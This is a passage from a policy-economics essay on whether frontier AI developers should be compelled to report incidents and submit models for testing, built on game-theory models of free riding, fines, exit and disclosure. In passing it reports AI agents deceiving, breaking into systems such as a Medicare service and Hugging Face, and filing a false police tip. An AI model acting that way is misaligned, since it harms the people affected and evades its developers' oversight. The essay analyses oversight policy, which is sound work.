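Nöldeke and Peña also showed that the probability of success falls as the group grows, even in the best equilibrium of this kind. In one of their examples, the group needs six contributors, and each contributor gives up a fifth as much as each person stands to gain. Groups of up to 22 have some chance of success, and larger ones have none. As they acknowledge, these results don't apply if the players deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to each other's past choices. AI developers do, and they know which of them are the largest, so they should find it easier to settle who goes first.

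Pivotal membership is more promising for incident reports than for tests. Reports from three companies may expose a flaw that a fourth company's models share, but testing three companies' models reveals much less about the fourth company's model, which may be the dangerous one.

### How well this fits AI

In laboratory experiments, people often cooperate more than the theory implies. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play Dixit and Olson's game. The results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted. Saijo, Yamato and Yokotani (2003), in *Non-Excludable Public Good Experiments*, let pairs of subjects choose whether to commit to contributing nothing. Over time, fewer of them did so. Saijo and Yamato attribute the cooperation in such experiments to spite, meaning that people accept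 a loss to hurt a free rider. A company with shareholders may be less willing to accept such a loss.

Other experiments are less encouraging. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few players joined a coalition that required members to do everything that would benefit the group. Asking less of members did not attract more players. Letting each member propose a minimum contribution and binding everyone to the lowest proposal did help. An industry agreement written this way would probably have modest terms, but it might achieve more than a demanding one that few developers sign.

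The small number of frontier developers weakens the free-rider prediction. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2019) gives a two-player example in which each player gets 6.68 if both join, while a player who stays out alone gets 6.97. Staying out gains a player little if the other joins and risks a large loss if the other also stays out, so each joins with a probability of 95%. The probability falls as more players are added. Five developers are still few enough to notice who stays out and to remember it in later dealings with that company.

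Differences in size also weaken the prediction, at least for the largest companies. If one developer received 40% of the benefit of its own report, it would get 12 and would report without further reward. The other four would get 4.5 each and would not report. A dominant company has the most to lose if an accident turns the public against AI, so it may be willing to report even if the others don't. OpenAI and Anthropic made a large share of the 2026 disclosures, which is consistent with this, but they also faced the most scrutiny.

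Rivalry strengthens the prediction. If each report also shifts business worth 1 from its author to each of the four rivals, a developer that reports alone loses 8 instead of 4, so it will report only if its private gain exceeds 8. If all five report, the shifts cancel out and each still gains 20. Rivalry can therefore make developers much less willing to report even when it doesn't reduce the gain from universal reporting.

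Kolt and colleagues write that disclosure can hurt a developer by revealing commercial secrets, damaging its reputation or exposing it to lawsuits. They add that developers may refuse to take these risks without assurance that competitors will take them too. Removing the author's name from a report could help, but readers can sometimes work out who wrote it. That would often be easy with only five developers who could have written it, so the small number of developers also has a drawback.

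Harm to outsiders makes silence more damaging and limits what an agreement among developers can achieve. If each report saved hospitals, government agencies and the public 50, on top of the 30 it brings developers, the developers' own gains and losses would not change. They would still stay silent, but each missing report would mean a net loss of 70 instead of 20.

Some reports may be worth little to other developers. If a report costs 10, brings the five developers 8 between them and saves outsiders 50, the developers would not write it even if they cooperated perfectly. This is an externality rather than free riding, because no developer is relying on another's effort. OpenAI's email to Services Australia may have been such a report. Competitors could have learned something from it, but the agency needed it most and would have had no say in any agreement among developers to send it sooner.

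## When does compulsion do better than a free choice to join?

Compulsion does better when a developer that declines to participate still benefits from others' participation, provided the expected penalty exceeds what it saves by declining. A free choice can do better when those who stay out gain nothing from the arrangement and harm nobody. A developer that refuses testing but releases its model anyway does not meet those conditions, and much of the theory in favour of choice therefore doesn't apply to it.

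### How large the fine must be

In the five-developer example, each developer gets 4 more by staying silent than by reporting, whatever the others do. A reporting duty makes reporting the better choice only if the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds 4. If a silent developer has a one-in-five chance of paying, the fine must exceed 20. With a fine of 21, a silent developer gains 4 but loses 4.2 on average in fines, so all five report. Each then gets 20 and nobody pays a fine.

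As before, let *c* be the cost of a report, *b* its total benefit, *n* the number of developers and *g* any private gain from reporting. A fine *F* with a chance *p* of payment is large enough if

*F* > (*c* − *b*/*n* − *g*) / *p*.

The required fine is sensitive to every term. If the chance of paying falls to one in ten, the fine must exceed 40. If the chance stays at one in five and reporting brings a developer a private gain of 3, a fine just above 5 is enough. If reporting instead shifts business worth 4 from the developer to its rivals, the fine must exceed 40.

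Suppose one unit in the example is worth $100,000. A report then costs its author $1 million, and the fine must exceed $2 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low, as would New York's maximum for a first violation, but New York's $3 million for later violations would be enough. A startup below the revenue threshold in these laws faces an expected fine of zero. Nobody knows what a report costs a developer, but the calculation shows why a fine that sounds large may have no effect.

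A company can also be much less likely to pay a fine than to be caught. For example, it can dispute whether a model's deception raised the risk of catastrophe enough to be reportable. If it wins half of these disputes, the fine must be twice as large to deter equally well.

### When enforcement is spread thin

So far, each silent developer has faced the same risk of a fine, however many others are silent. A small regulator may be unable to keep that risk the same. Suppose it has the staff for only one case, so it picks one silent developer at random and fines that developer 10.

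| Other silent developers | Chance of the fine | Expected fine | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | Report |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | Report |
| 2 | 33% | 3.3 | Stay silent |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5 | Stay silent |
| 4 | 20% | 2 | Stay silent |

Universal reporting is now stable, because a developer that stops reporting while the others continue is certain to be fined 10. Universal silence is also stable, because when all five developers stay silent, each faces an expected fine of only 2. The same law, with the same fine and staff, can therefore succeed or fail depending on how many developers comply at the start. A fine above 4 is enough to preserve universal reporting, but ending universal silence requires a fine above 20.

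This favours making an activity compulsory after most companies have taken it up. Five American developers already have testing agreements with CAISI, so a testing duty might need only modest penalties, at least if those developers submit most of their models. Incident reporting is less consistent, so a reporting duty would probably need larger fines or more staff in its first years.

### Games that players can leave

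Letting people opt out is another way to escape universal silence. In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) studied an optional public goods game, in which each player can contribute, free-ride or stay out. A player who stays out gets a fixed payoff whatever the others do, but no share of the public good.

For example, suppose that contributing costs 1, that the game triples all contributions and divides the total equally among those taking part, and that anyone who leaves gets 1. In a group of five, each member nets 2 if all contribute, which is better than leaving, and 0 if all free-ride, which is worse.

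In a group of five, a contribution returns only 0.6 to the person who makes it, so free riders do better than contributors and their numbers grow. Once free riders are common, taking part yields less than 1, so people leave and the groups shrink. In a group of two, a contribution returns 1.5 to the contributor, so contributors multiply, the groups grow again and free riding returns. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, an online tutorial on the 2002 paper, explains that the shift back to contributing begins when the typical group becomes smaller than the number that multiplies contributions, which is three here.

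Leaving therefore prevents permanent free riding but doesn't produce permanent cooperation. *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game* (Boun My and Chalvignac, 2009) gave the idea some experimental support, finding that an attractive exit option raised contributions and counteracted their usual decline over time.

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) added players who contribute and also pay 0.3 to fine each free rider 1. It simulated a population of 100 in which people mostly copy whoever is doing well and occasionally choose a behaviour at random. When random choices are rare, almost everyone behaves alike most of the time, so the results give the share of time each behaviour prevails.

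| Behaviour that prevails | Nobody can leave | Leaving allowed, no fines | Leaving allowed, with fines | Leaving allowed, leavers fined too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing and fining | 0% | – | 72% | 40% |
| Contributing only | 0% | 39% | 14% | 24% |
| Free riding | 100% | 13% | 5% | 8% |
| Leaving | – | 48% | 9% | 28% |

When nobody can leave, a lone punisher among four free riders spends 1.2 on fining them and achieves nothing lasting. If people can leave, the free riders eventually do, and punishers can start again in small groups. Two punishers who form a group get 2 each, while those who left get 1. Once punishers are common, free riders do worse than they do. A free rider among four punishers gets 2.4 from their contributions but pays 4 in fines, while each punisher still makes 1.1.

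The last column is the table's strongest evidence against compulsion. When punishers also fined the people who left, they prevailed 40% of the time, down from 72%. Fining leavers helps protect established punishers but makes it harder for punishers to become established. Hauert and colleagues concluded that stricter coercion may be an inefficient way to increase cooperation.

### Smaller penalties under a central authority

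AI companies don't usually fine each other, so a model with a regulator fits them better. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) models a central authority that punishes free riders. Everyone who takes part pays an entrance fee. The authority sets a total penalty in proportion to the size of the group, and the free riders split it, so each pays less when there are more of them. The penalty is diluted in the same way as in the example of the regulator with one case.

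Sasaki (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, worked out every possible outcome of the model. Let *c* be the cost of contributing, *n* the size of the group and *δ* the penalty per participant. If nobody can leave, there are three possibilities:

- If *δ* is below *c*/*n*, everyone ends up free riding.
- If *δ* is above *c*, everyone ends up contributing.
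- If *δ* is in between, either outcome can last, depending on where the population starts.

With a cost of 1 and groups of five, the two limits are 0.2 and 1. Solving Sasaki's equation shows that with a penalty of 0.25, cooperation spreads only if about 89% of people already contribute, while with a penalty of 0.5, about 52% is enough. Below those shares, the population returns to universal free riding, and the penalty is too weak to reverse it.

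If people can leave, any penalty above 0.2 eventually produces full cooperation, even if everyone free-rides at first. The free riders pay a fee and penalties to belong to groups that produce nothing, so they quit. A few people then form new groups by chance. Some of these groups contain mostly contributors and do well enough that others copy them. The penalty is now strong enough to keep free riders from taking over again. The authority can thus get full cooperation with a fifth of the penalty that compulsion might require, or a hundredth in groups of 100.

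Sasaki and colleagues found much the same result when the authority punished only one free rider as an example, when it capped individual penalties, and when participants paid for enforcement through their fees. But the population may swing sharply between leaving, contributing and free riding before it settles. A fishing cooperative may be able to tolerate that, but with frontier AI, the accident that the arrangement was meant to prevent might happen during a single bad swing.

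### When the exit option destroys cooperation

An exit option can also reduce cooperation, most clearly when the authority relies on small rewards instead of penalties. In one such case, the same groups of five pay an entrance fee of 0.5 each, contributions are tripled and shared among the other participants, and contributors divide a reward budget of 0.25 per participant. If nobody can leave, Sasaki's equation implies that about 11% of people contribute. A free rider then gets about 0.34 from others' contributions, less than the fee. If people can leave for a payoff of 0, they do, and cooperation falls from about 11% to zero.

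This happens only when the reward is between 0.2 and about 0.28 per participant, and those who leave are slightly better off. However, anyone outside the group who depended on the contributions loses them. If hospitals and government agencies benefit from incident reports, they gain something even from a scheme in which one developer in nine reports.

The option to stay out also ends cooperation if taking part is too expensive. In this example, with penalties as the only incentive, a fee of 2 or more would use up everything a fully cooperative group can earn, so everyone would stay out. If the penalty is below 0.2, people keep returning to the safe payoff and cooperate only briefly in between.

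Laboratory evidence doesn't clearly favour combining exit with penalties. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, found that punishment increased cooperation more than rewards did when each was used alone. When people could choose whether to take part, rewards had the stronger effect, the opposite of what one would expect from Sasaki's model. The experimenters' explanation was that combining exit with rewards led people to expect better behaviour from each other, and a model in which people only copy successful behaviour leaves out such expectations.

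### Is a developer that declines really a leaver?

All these models assume that a leaver neither benefits from the public good nor affects anyone else. For AI, this is the assumption most likely to fail. Mathew and Boyd (2008), in *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?*, showed that the exit result depends on special assumptions about payoffs.

In the five-developer example, a developer that truly left would have to give up frontier models and do something else, such as selling business software for a safe profit of 5. A developer that merely declines to report stays in the market and can read everyone else's reports.

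| Other developers that report | Gain from reporting | Gain from declining but staying in the market | Gain from leaving the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 | 5 |

In the exit models, people who have left return as cooperation spreads, because contributors' payoffs rise while the leavers' payoff stays the same. Here, a developer that had left the market would return and report if at least two others were reporting and reporting was a condition of entry. A developer that declines to report but stays in the market gains another 6 from each report by someone else, so its incentive to join doesn't grow as more developers report. It is a free rider in the sense of the original game, even if its choice is called "opting out".

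A developer that declines testing can also harm the others. Suppose each untested model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs every other company 30 through lost customers and emergency regulation. Each untested model then costs every other company 3 on average. Even a company that has moved to business software might lose contracts after such an accident, so its supposedly safe payoff may also fall.

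Hauert and colleagues acknowledged that participation in some public goods, such as the preservation of the climate, is obligatory, and that free riding there is widespread. Protection from a catastrophic AI accident is more like the climate than a hunting party that anyone can skip. The exit models therefore don't show that voluntary testing would protect people better than compulsory testing. Without a real exit, the regulator must again find a penalty large enough to change behaviour, as in the first calculation.

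#### What would count as leaving

A company can come close to a real exit by keeping its models below the capability or training compute at which the law applies, or by not building frontier models at all. Not releasing a finished model is only a partial exit, because most of the incidents of 2026 happened while developers were training or testing models internally. Moving to another country is hardly an exit if the company still sells its model online to the same customers, or if an accident there would affect people everywhere.

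In Sasaki's model, people are free to stay out, but the authority can bar anyone who refuses to pay the fee. The nearest equivalent in AI is a duty to report and test that applies to everyone who trains or releases a frontier model. Companies may still choose whether to enter that business. Read this way, the exit models support compulsory rules for everyone in the market, combined with freedom to leave it. They give little support to letting a company release a frontier model and decline the test.

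If mandatory testing and reporting were so expensive that careful companies could not make a profit, they would leave the market along with the careless ones, and the public would lose useful products.

Kolt and colleagues propose shutting non-contributors out of shared reports, which would make a voluntary scheme more like the games in these models. But an excluded developer could still release a dangerous AI model, so exclusion suits reporting better than testing.

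The models also describe large populations in which people experiment and copy each other over many rounds. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and their lawyers can read a statute before it takes effect, so the developers may settle on universal reporting much faster than the models imply. They may also deliberately keep a bad arrangement going, since so few of them need to agree to it.

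### Promises with penalties

Developers could instead choose whether to make a safety promise and face punishment only if they break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea in a model of two developers racing for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example, but risks a disaster that would wipe out all its gains.

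Which behaviour is best depends on the probability of disaster:

- Below about 33%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. They finish in two-thirds of the time, which more than makes up for the risk of losing everything.
- Between about 33% and 78%, both would do better if both were safe, but each is tempted to be unsafe and win the whole prize. This is the dilemma that a regulator might want to solve.
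- Above about 78%, being safe is also in each developer's own interest.

Punishing all unsafe conduct can make developers safer when the probability of disaster is in the middle range. In the lowest range, a punishment that is effective and easy to impose also suppresses risk-taking that makes the developers better off overall, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range, but it would have to know the probability of disaster in advance. Regulators rarely know this about a new technology, and by the time they find out, the technology may be too widespread to control.

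Under the alternative, both developers may agree beforehand to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. If a developer accepts and then cheats, its rival or an institution penalizes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses can act unsafely without punishment.

In the middle range, refusing to promise brings little advantage. Developers willing to promise don't act safely when the other side refuses, so the refuser gets no head start. Two developers that promise and keep their word do better than two that race, so others copy them. In the lowest range, both developers do better by racing, so they refuse to promise. Developers therefore adjust their behaviour to the risk without the regulator having to measure it.

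The promise scheme does better than general punishment when risk is low, because it lets developers move fast. It also does better at medium risk if punishment is burdensome or weak, because it reduces unsafe conduct. If punishment is highly effective, general punishment can also produce safe conduct across much of the medium-risk range, so promises add less there. When punishment is weak, some developers under the promise scheme still promise safety to reassure a rival and then race.

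Companies chose to sign the White House accord, as they would in this scheme, but it has no legal penalty for breaking a promise. New York will have penalties for breaking a published safety framework, but large developers must publish one. Anthropic's revised scaling policy is conditional, since a pause now depends on the company's lead over its competitors. None of the three combines a free choice, a condition that others join, and a penalty for cheating.

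A bigger problem is that the disaster in the model hurts only the developer that took the risk. A 30% chance of disaster counts as a low risk only because the calculation leaves out everyone else. Suppose each disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the value of the prize. Ignoring the smaller gains and losses along the way, unsafe development would then be better overall only if the chance of disaster were below about 3%, instead of 33%. The developers' choices would not change, so they would still refuse to promise at risks well above 3%. In that range, punishing all unsafe conduct would do better than leaving refusers alone.

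#### Paying companies to promise

A government that prefers voluntary commitments must decide whether to spend its money on getting companies to join or on making sure they comply. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models this choice for two firms that do best by adopting different technologies. The firms can commit to this beforehand, with the firm that gets the more profitable technology compensating the other.

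When the whole budget went to compliance, rewards for keeping the commitment produced more coordination than penalties for breaking it, whatever the size of the budget. In one of the two games studied, coordination fell steadily as more of the reward budget went to a bonus for joining, and it was almost zero when most of the money went there. A firm could collect the bonus and then break its promise. A government that celebrates the number of companies signing an accord might be making the same mistake of rewarding companies for joining rather than for complying.

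Sasaki and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on rewards and penalties, partly because the authority in their model has to keep paying rewards as long as people cooperate, but has no penalties to collect if everyone avoids them. Ogbo and colleagues assumed that a unit of budget changes a firm's payoff by the same amount whether it is spent on rewards or penalties. The firms in their model also had to coordinate on different choices, which is not much like reporting incidents. Choosing between rewards and penalties for AI developers based on either model alone would be unwise.

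### A weak safety rule can backfire

Compulsion can make a product less safe if the law applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that contribute to one product. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The generalist invests in safety first, the specialist then adds to that investment, and they share the revenue.

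In their simplest example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, because beyond that point the cost of more safety exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety level is then 0.5, and each company's profit is 0.1875.

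Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the law lets the generalist invest nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference or abandon the product. The specialist adds all 0.49 itself because doing so still leaves it a tiny profit. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is less safe than before.

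| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss in this example is only 0.01, but a weaker rule can cause a larger one. With the revenue split equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the generalist stop investing, and the product then only just meets the minimum. A minimum slightly above 0.375 would reduce safety by about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some weak rule reduces safety for every fixed split in which both companies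 get a share.

A strong rule for the specialist alone improves safety, but the generalist takes nearly all the profit. Rules for both companies do better, doubling safety and raising both profits by a third (last row of the table). Neither company would invest that much without the law, because each pays for all of its own investment but gets only half the revenue. Compulsion lets each trust the other to invest, whereas under a voluntary agreement to invest more, the specialist could go back on its word after the generalist had paid.

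For the same reason, five developers might welcome a reporting duty that none of them would follow alone. This may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they would welcome a law on notifying victims, though companies can also have less admirable reasons for supporting regulation.

The finding that regulation can backfire mainly concerns weak rules that apply only to companies that adapt or deploy AI. The laws in California, New York and the EU are different because they all cover the developers of the most capable models. A government would come closer to the harmful case if it exempted model developers and regulated only the hospitals or banks that use their models.

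The model also assumes that the law sets a minimum level of safety, that everyone can measure it, and that penalties are strict enough to ensure compliance. A duty to report incidents does not set a minimum, and neither does a duty to submit an AI model for testing if the developer may release it whatever the result. The American AI Security Act would come closer, because developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

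### Conditions that favour each

In the table, "choice" means that a company may stay out without penalty, even if the rules bind those who join.

| Condition | Favours | Result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that declines still benefits from the others' reports | Compulsion | In the five-developer example, silence always pays 4 more than reporting |
| The expected fine can exceed what silence saves | Compulsion | A fine above 20 is enough at a one-in-five chance of paying |
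| Enforcement is thin, but most developers already comply | Compulsion | A single case with a fine above 4 preserves universal reporting |
| Nobody can escape the effects of an accident | Compulsion | The exit models of Hauert and colleagues don't apply to goods such as the climate |
| The authority can offer only small rewards, and outsiders need the contributions | Compulsion | In Sasaki's model, exit can reduce partial cooperation to zero |
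| Two companies share the work of making a product safe | Compulsion for both | Laufer and colleagues found that well-placed minimums can raise safety and both profits |
| Leavers gain nothing and harm nobody, and penalties are modest | Choice, with penalties for members who free-ride | Sasaki and colleagues found that exit allows full cooperation at 1/*n* of the penalty |
| The risk is unknown, and a disaster would hurt only those who took it | Choice, with penalties for broken promises | Han and colleagues found that this avoids punishing useful risk-taking |
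| The only rule on offer is a weak minimum for the specialist | No rule | In the example from Laufer and colleagues, a minimum of 0.49 reduced safety from 0.5 to 0.49 |

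## Can a duty to disclose discourage testing?

Yes, a developer that must publish whatever its tests find may decide not to run them. The risk is greatest when the law does not require the test and a bad result would seriously harm the company. Incident reporting has the same weakness, because a company can report only the incidents it discovers and may avoid looking for them. A government can respond by requiring companies to look for problems, or by reducing the harm they suffer from reporting them.

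### Would customers force the truth out anyway?

A disclosure duty may be unnecessary if customers assume the worst about any company that stays silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made this argument about a seller with no competitors, and Paul Milgrom reached a similar result in the same year. Grossman's example is a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller claims on the label that the box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, the buyer concludes the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

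The same thing, which economists call unravelling, could happen with AI models. Suppose five models would be worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to customers who knew how safe each one was. If every developer is silent, customers pay the average, 30. The developers of the two best models do better by publishing their test results. Customers then expect the remaining three to be worth 20 on average, so the developer of the model worth 30 publishes too. The average falls to 15, the developer of the model worth 20 publishes, and customers can infer that the last model is the least safe.

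It depends on several conditions:

- *Outsiders can check the claim cheaply.* Anyone can count apples, but few customers can check a claim that a model won't help with a biological weapon.
- *Publishing costs little.* If it cost 6 in the example, the fourth developer would be left with 14 after publishing and would get 15 by staying silent. Publishing can also help competitors, and Darrough (1993) notes that some firms in a market with few sellers therefore gain by hiding information.
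- *Customers understand the risk.* Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a monopolist is less likely to disclose a product's bad effects when more of its customers are unaware that such effects are possible.
- *Customers bear the harm.* A bank that uses a model to write software loses little if the same model helps someone attack a hospital, so it has little reason to pay less for a model whose developer says nothing about that risk.
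- *Customers know that the seller knows.* Silence is damning only if the company must have something to hide.

For the most serious AI risks, the fourth condition is probably enough to defeat the argument. Most victims of a pathogen or a large cyberattack would never have bought the model, so they could not punish the developer for not disclosing by paying it less.

The last condition fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has tested. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that unravelling then stops early, because a company with bad results can pass as one that hasn't tested. In the example, suppose customers believe that half of all developers have tested their models. Developers whose models turned out to be worth 10 or 20 stay silent, as do developers that haven't tested. Customers will pay about 25.7 for a model from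 a silent developer, which is more than the bad models are worth but less than the 30 that an untested model is worth on average.

A developer that hasn't run tests would like to prove that it has no results to hide. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor couldn't establish this, but that the state sometimes could, because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

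Suppose a test costs a developer 5 and has a 70% chance of a good result, which is worth 10 in sales and reputation. A bad result costs the developer 40 if published and nothing if kept private.

If the developer may withhold bad results, its average gain from testing is 0.7 × 10 − 5 = 2, so it tests. If it must publish every result, its average gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 − 5 = −10, so it doesn't test. The public then misses the good news it would have had 70% of the time, and it doesn't learn of any bad news either. The developer also loses the chance to find and fix a flaw.

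With these payoffs, a developer that must publish the result will test only if it is more than 90% confident of a good one, while a developer that may withhold the result will test if it is more than 50% confident. A duty to publish therefore mainly discourages tests of the models developers are least sure about, which are the ones that most need testing.

Lax enforcement doesn't solve this, because a penalty too weak to make a developer publish a bad result can still be strong enough to stop it from testing. Suppose the developer could hide a bad result, but the risk of exposure and a fine would cost it 20 on average. It would hide the result rather than publish it and lose 40. But testing would then bring it 7 − 6 − 5 = −4, so it still doesn't test. It also won't test at any other average cost of hiding above about 6.7.

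*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that a seller who can test its product at no cost will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Presumably, a seller free to hide bad results has no reason not to test, so buyers assume it has tested and take silence as bad news. Under a duty to disclose, a law-abiding seller that says nothing can't have tested, so buyers treat its product as average rather than assume it is hiding a bad result.

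#### Which rule is better for society?

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers everything companies know and lets them interpret silence correctly. Voluntary disclosure leads more companies to test, partly because they can hide bad results and partly because customers are suspicious of silence. Companies then disclose more good results, and some customers buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. Companies may test too little under a mandatory rule because customers get part of the benefit of testing. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth half as much to the company as to society.

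This argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for frontier AI, where governments want warnings of danger more than reassurance about safe products. But the model understates the value of testing. In the model, a product's risk stays the same after the company learns about it, whereas an AI developer that finds a weakness can often repair it. Even a secret test can protect the public, but only if the developer acts on the result.

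Economists disagree about whether sellers need the freedom to stay silent. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. In his model, buyers may need the freedom to stay silent, since otherwise they might not investigate what something is worth. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that his result for sellers depends on both sides being equally well informed before anyone investigates. If sellers already know more than buyers, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome, and Bar-Gill and Porat identify conditions under which voluntary disclosure does better. AI developers surely know more about their models than their customers do, even before a formal test.

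### Pairing disclosure with a duty to test

A duty to disclose works better with a duty to test, or with protection for companies that test. For testing to be worthwhile in the example, either the expected penalty for not testing would have to exceed 10, or protection would have to reduce the loss from a bad result from 40 to less than about 6.7. Protection might do this by giving the developer time to repair the model before publishing. Making the test free would not be enough by itself, since the developer would still lose 5 on average, but it would work if the loss from a bad result also fell below about 23.

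Polinsky and Shavell agree that companies should have to disclose everything if the government can perfectly control how much they test. They doubt that it can, because regulators don't know enough. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A government that lists the AI tests it requires will probably leave similar gaps, and a duty to publish would discourage developers from running the missing tests.

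Developers may also choose an easier test. Suppose it costs the same 5 and 98% of models pass it, but a pass is worth only 7 because customers know the test is easy.

| Developer's choice | Average gain if it may keep quiet | Average gain if it must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous test | 2 | −10 |
| Gentle test | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| No test | 0 | 0 |

The duty to publish makes the gentle test the best choice. A regulator that counted tests would see no decline, even though the tests had become much less informative. Sellers may choose crude tests even without such a duty. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for certification.

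A duty to disclose is less likely to discourage testing in the European Union than in New York. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer can't lawfully avoid bad results by skipping a test or choosing an obviously weak one. In New York, large developers write much of their own safety frameworks, so one that worried about publicity could promise fewer or easier tests.

It is uncertain how much AI developers fear a bad result. Anthropic apparently suffered little beyond bad headlines when it published its finding about Opus 4.6 and chemical weapons, but in June it lost its best models for nearly three weeks over guardrails that users could bypass. Developers need to test their models for commercial reasons, so a disclosure duty is unlikely to end testing. It is more likely to discourage optional tests, such as a long search for deception that no customer has asked about.

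### Incidents that a company would rather not find

A duty to report only the incidents a company discovers rewards weak monitoring. In the example with five developers, each report leaves the developer that files it 4 worse off. In the earlier example of two companies with 100 incidents a year each, one detects 60 and the other 10. If both must report every incident they detect, reporting at that rate leaves the first company 240 a year worse off and the second 40. The first company would do better to watch its models less closely, unless its better monitoring brings other benefits, such as early repairs, worth at least 200 a year more than the monitoring costs.

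Anthropic found most of its known incidents by searching old transcripts, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in the same way. No law seems to have required either search. If every discovery had led to a compulsory report, each company would have had a reason to search fewer transcripts. Even New York's reporting deadline, which can start when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, may never start for a company that keeps no useful logs.

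One remedy is to require monitoring directly, for example by making the tamper-evident logs in the voluntary federal practices compulsory. Another is to hold a company responsible for incidents it should have discovered, but someone would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable for agents that carry out billions of runs.

A government could also count the deadline from when the incident happens. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so under a 72-hour rule of this kind it would have been in breach for more than two months before it knew. Companies would have a strong reason to detect incidents quickly, but also to hide any they discovered late. Such a rule would need to make reporting worthwhile even for a company that has already missed the deadline.

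### A smaller fine for those who report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out that a company that reports a violation should have its fine reduced to, or slightly below, what it would pay on average if it kept quiet.

For example, suppose a regulator catches one concealed violation in ten and fines the company 100. Concealment then costs 10 on average. If the fine for a reported violation is 9.9, the company does slightly better by reporting. Its incentive to prevent violations hardly changes, because each one still costs it about 10. A full amnesty would also encourage reporting, but the company would then have little reason to avoid violations.

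The discount can also save the regulator money. Suppose 30 of 100 companies have committed a violation, and the regulator examines a random tenth of companies at a cost of 20 per examination. Without self-reporting, its ten examinations cost 200. If the 30 violators report themselves, it examines only a tenth of the other 70, which costs 140. The regulator saves 60 on examinations but has to collect 30 fines instead of about three. The saving disappears if each of the 27 extra fines costs more than about 2.2 to process.

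That saving is unlikely to be the main benefit with AI, because an early report can prevent further harm. Kaplow and Shavell mention this advantage of early reporting for toxic spills.

The right discount depends on how likely the regulator was to find out anyway. If it had an 80% chance of catching the company, the fine for a company that reports itself should be just under 80 instead of 10. By this logic, OpenAI would have deserved a smaller discount for admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack after Hugging Face announced the break-in than for coming forward before anyone else knew.

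California's and New York's laws don't fit this scheme neatly. They penalise a developer for failing to report an incident but set no separate fine for the incident itself. A developer that reports may therefore owe the state nothing unless it also broke its own safety framework. The larger threats come from customers, prosecutors and private lawsuits, and a discount on a regulator's fine doesn't reduce them.

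#### When concealment is rarely caught

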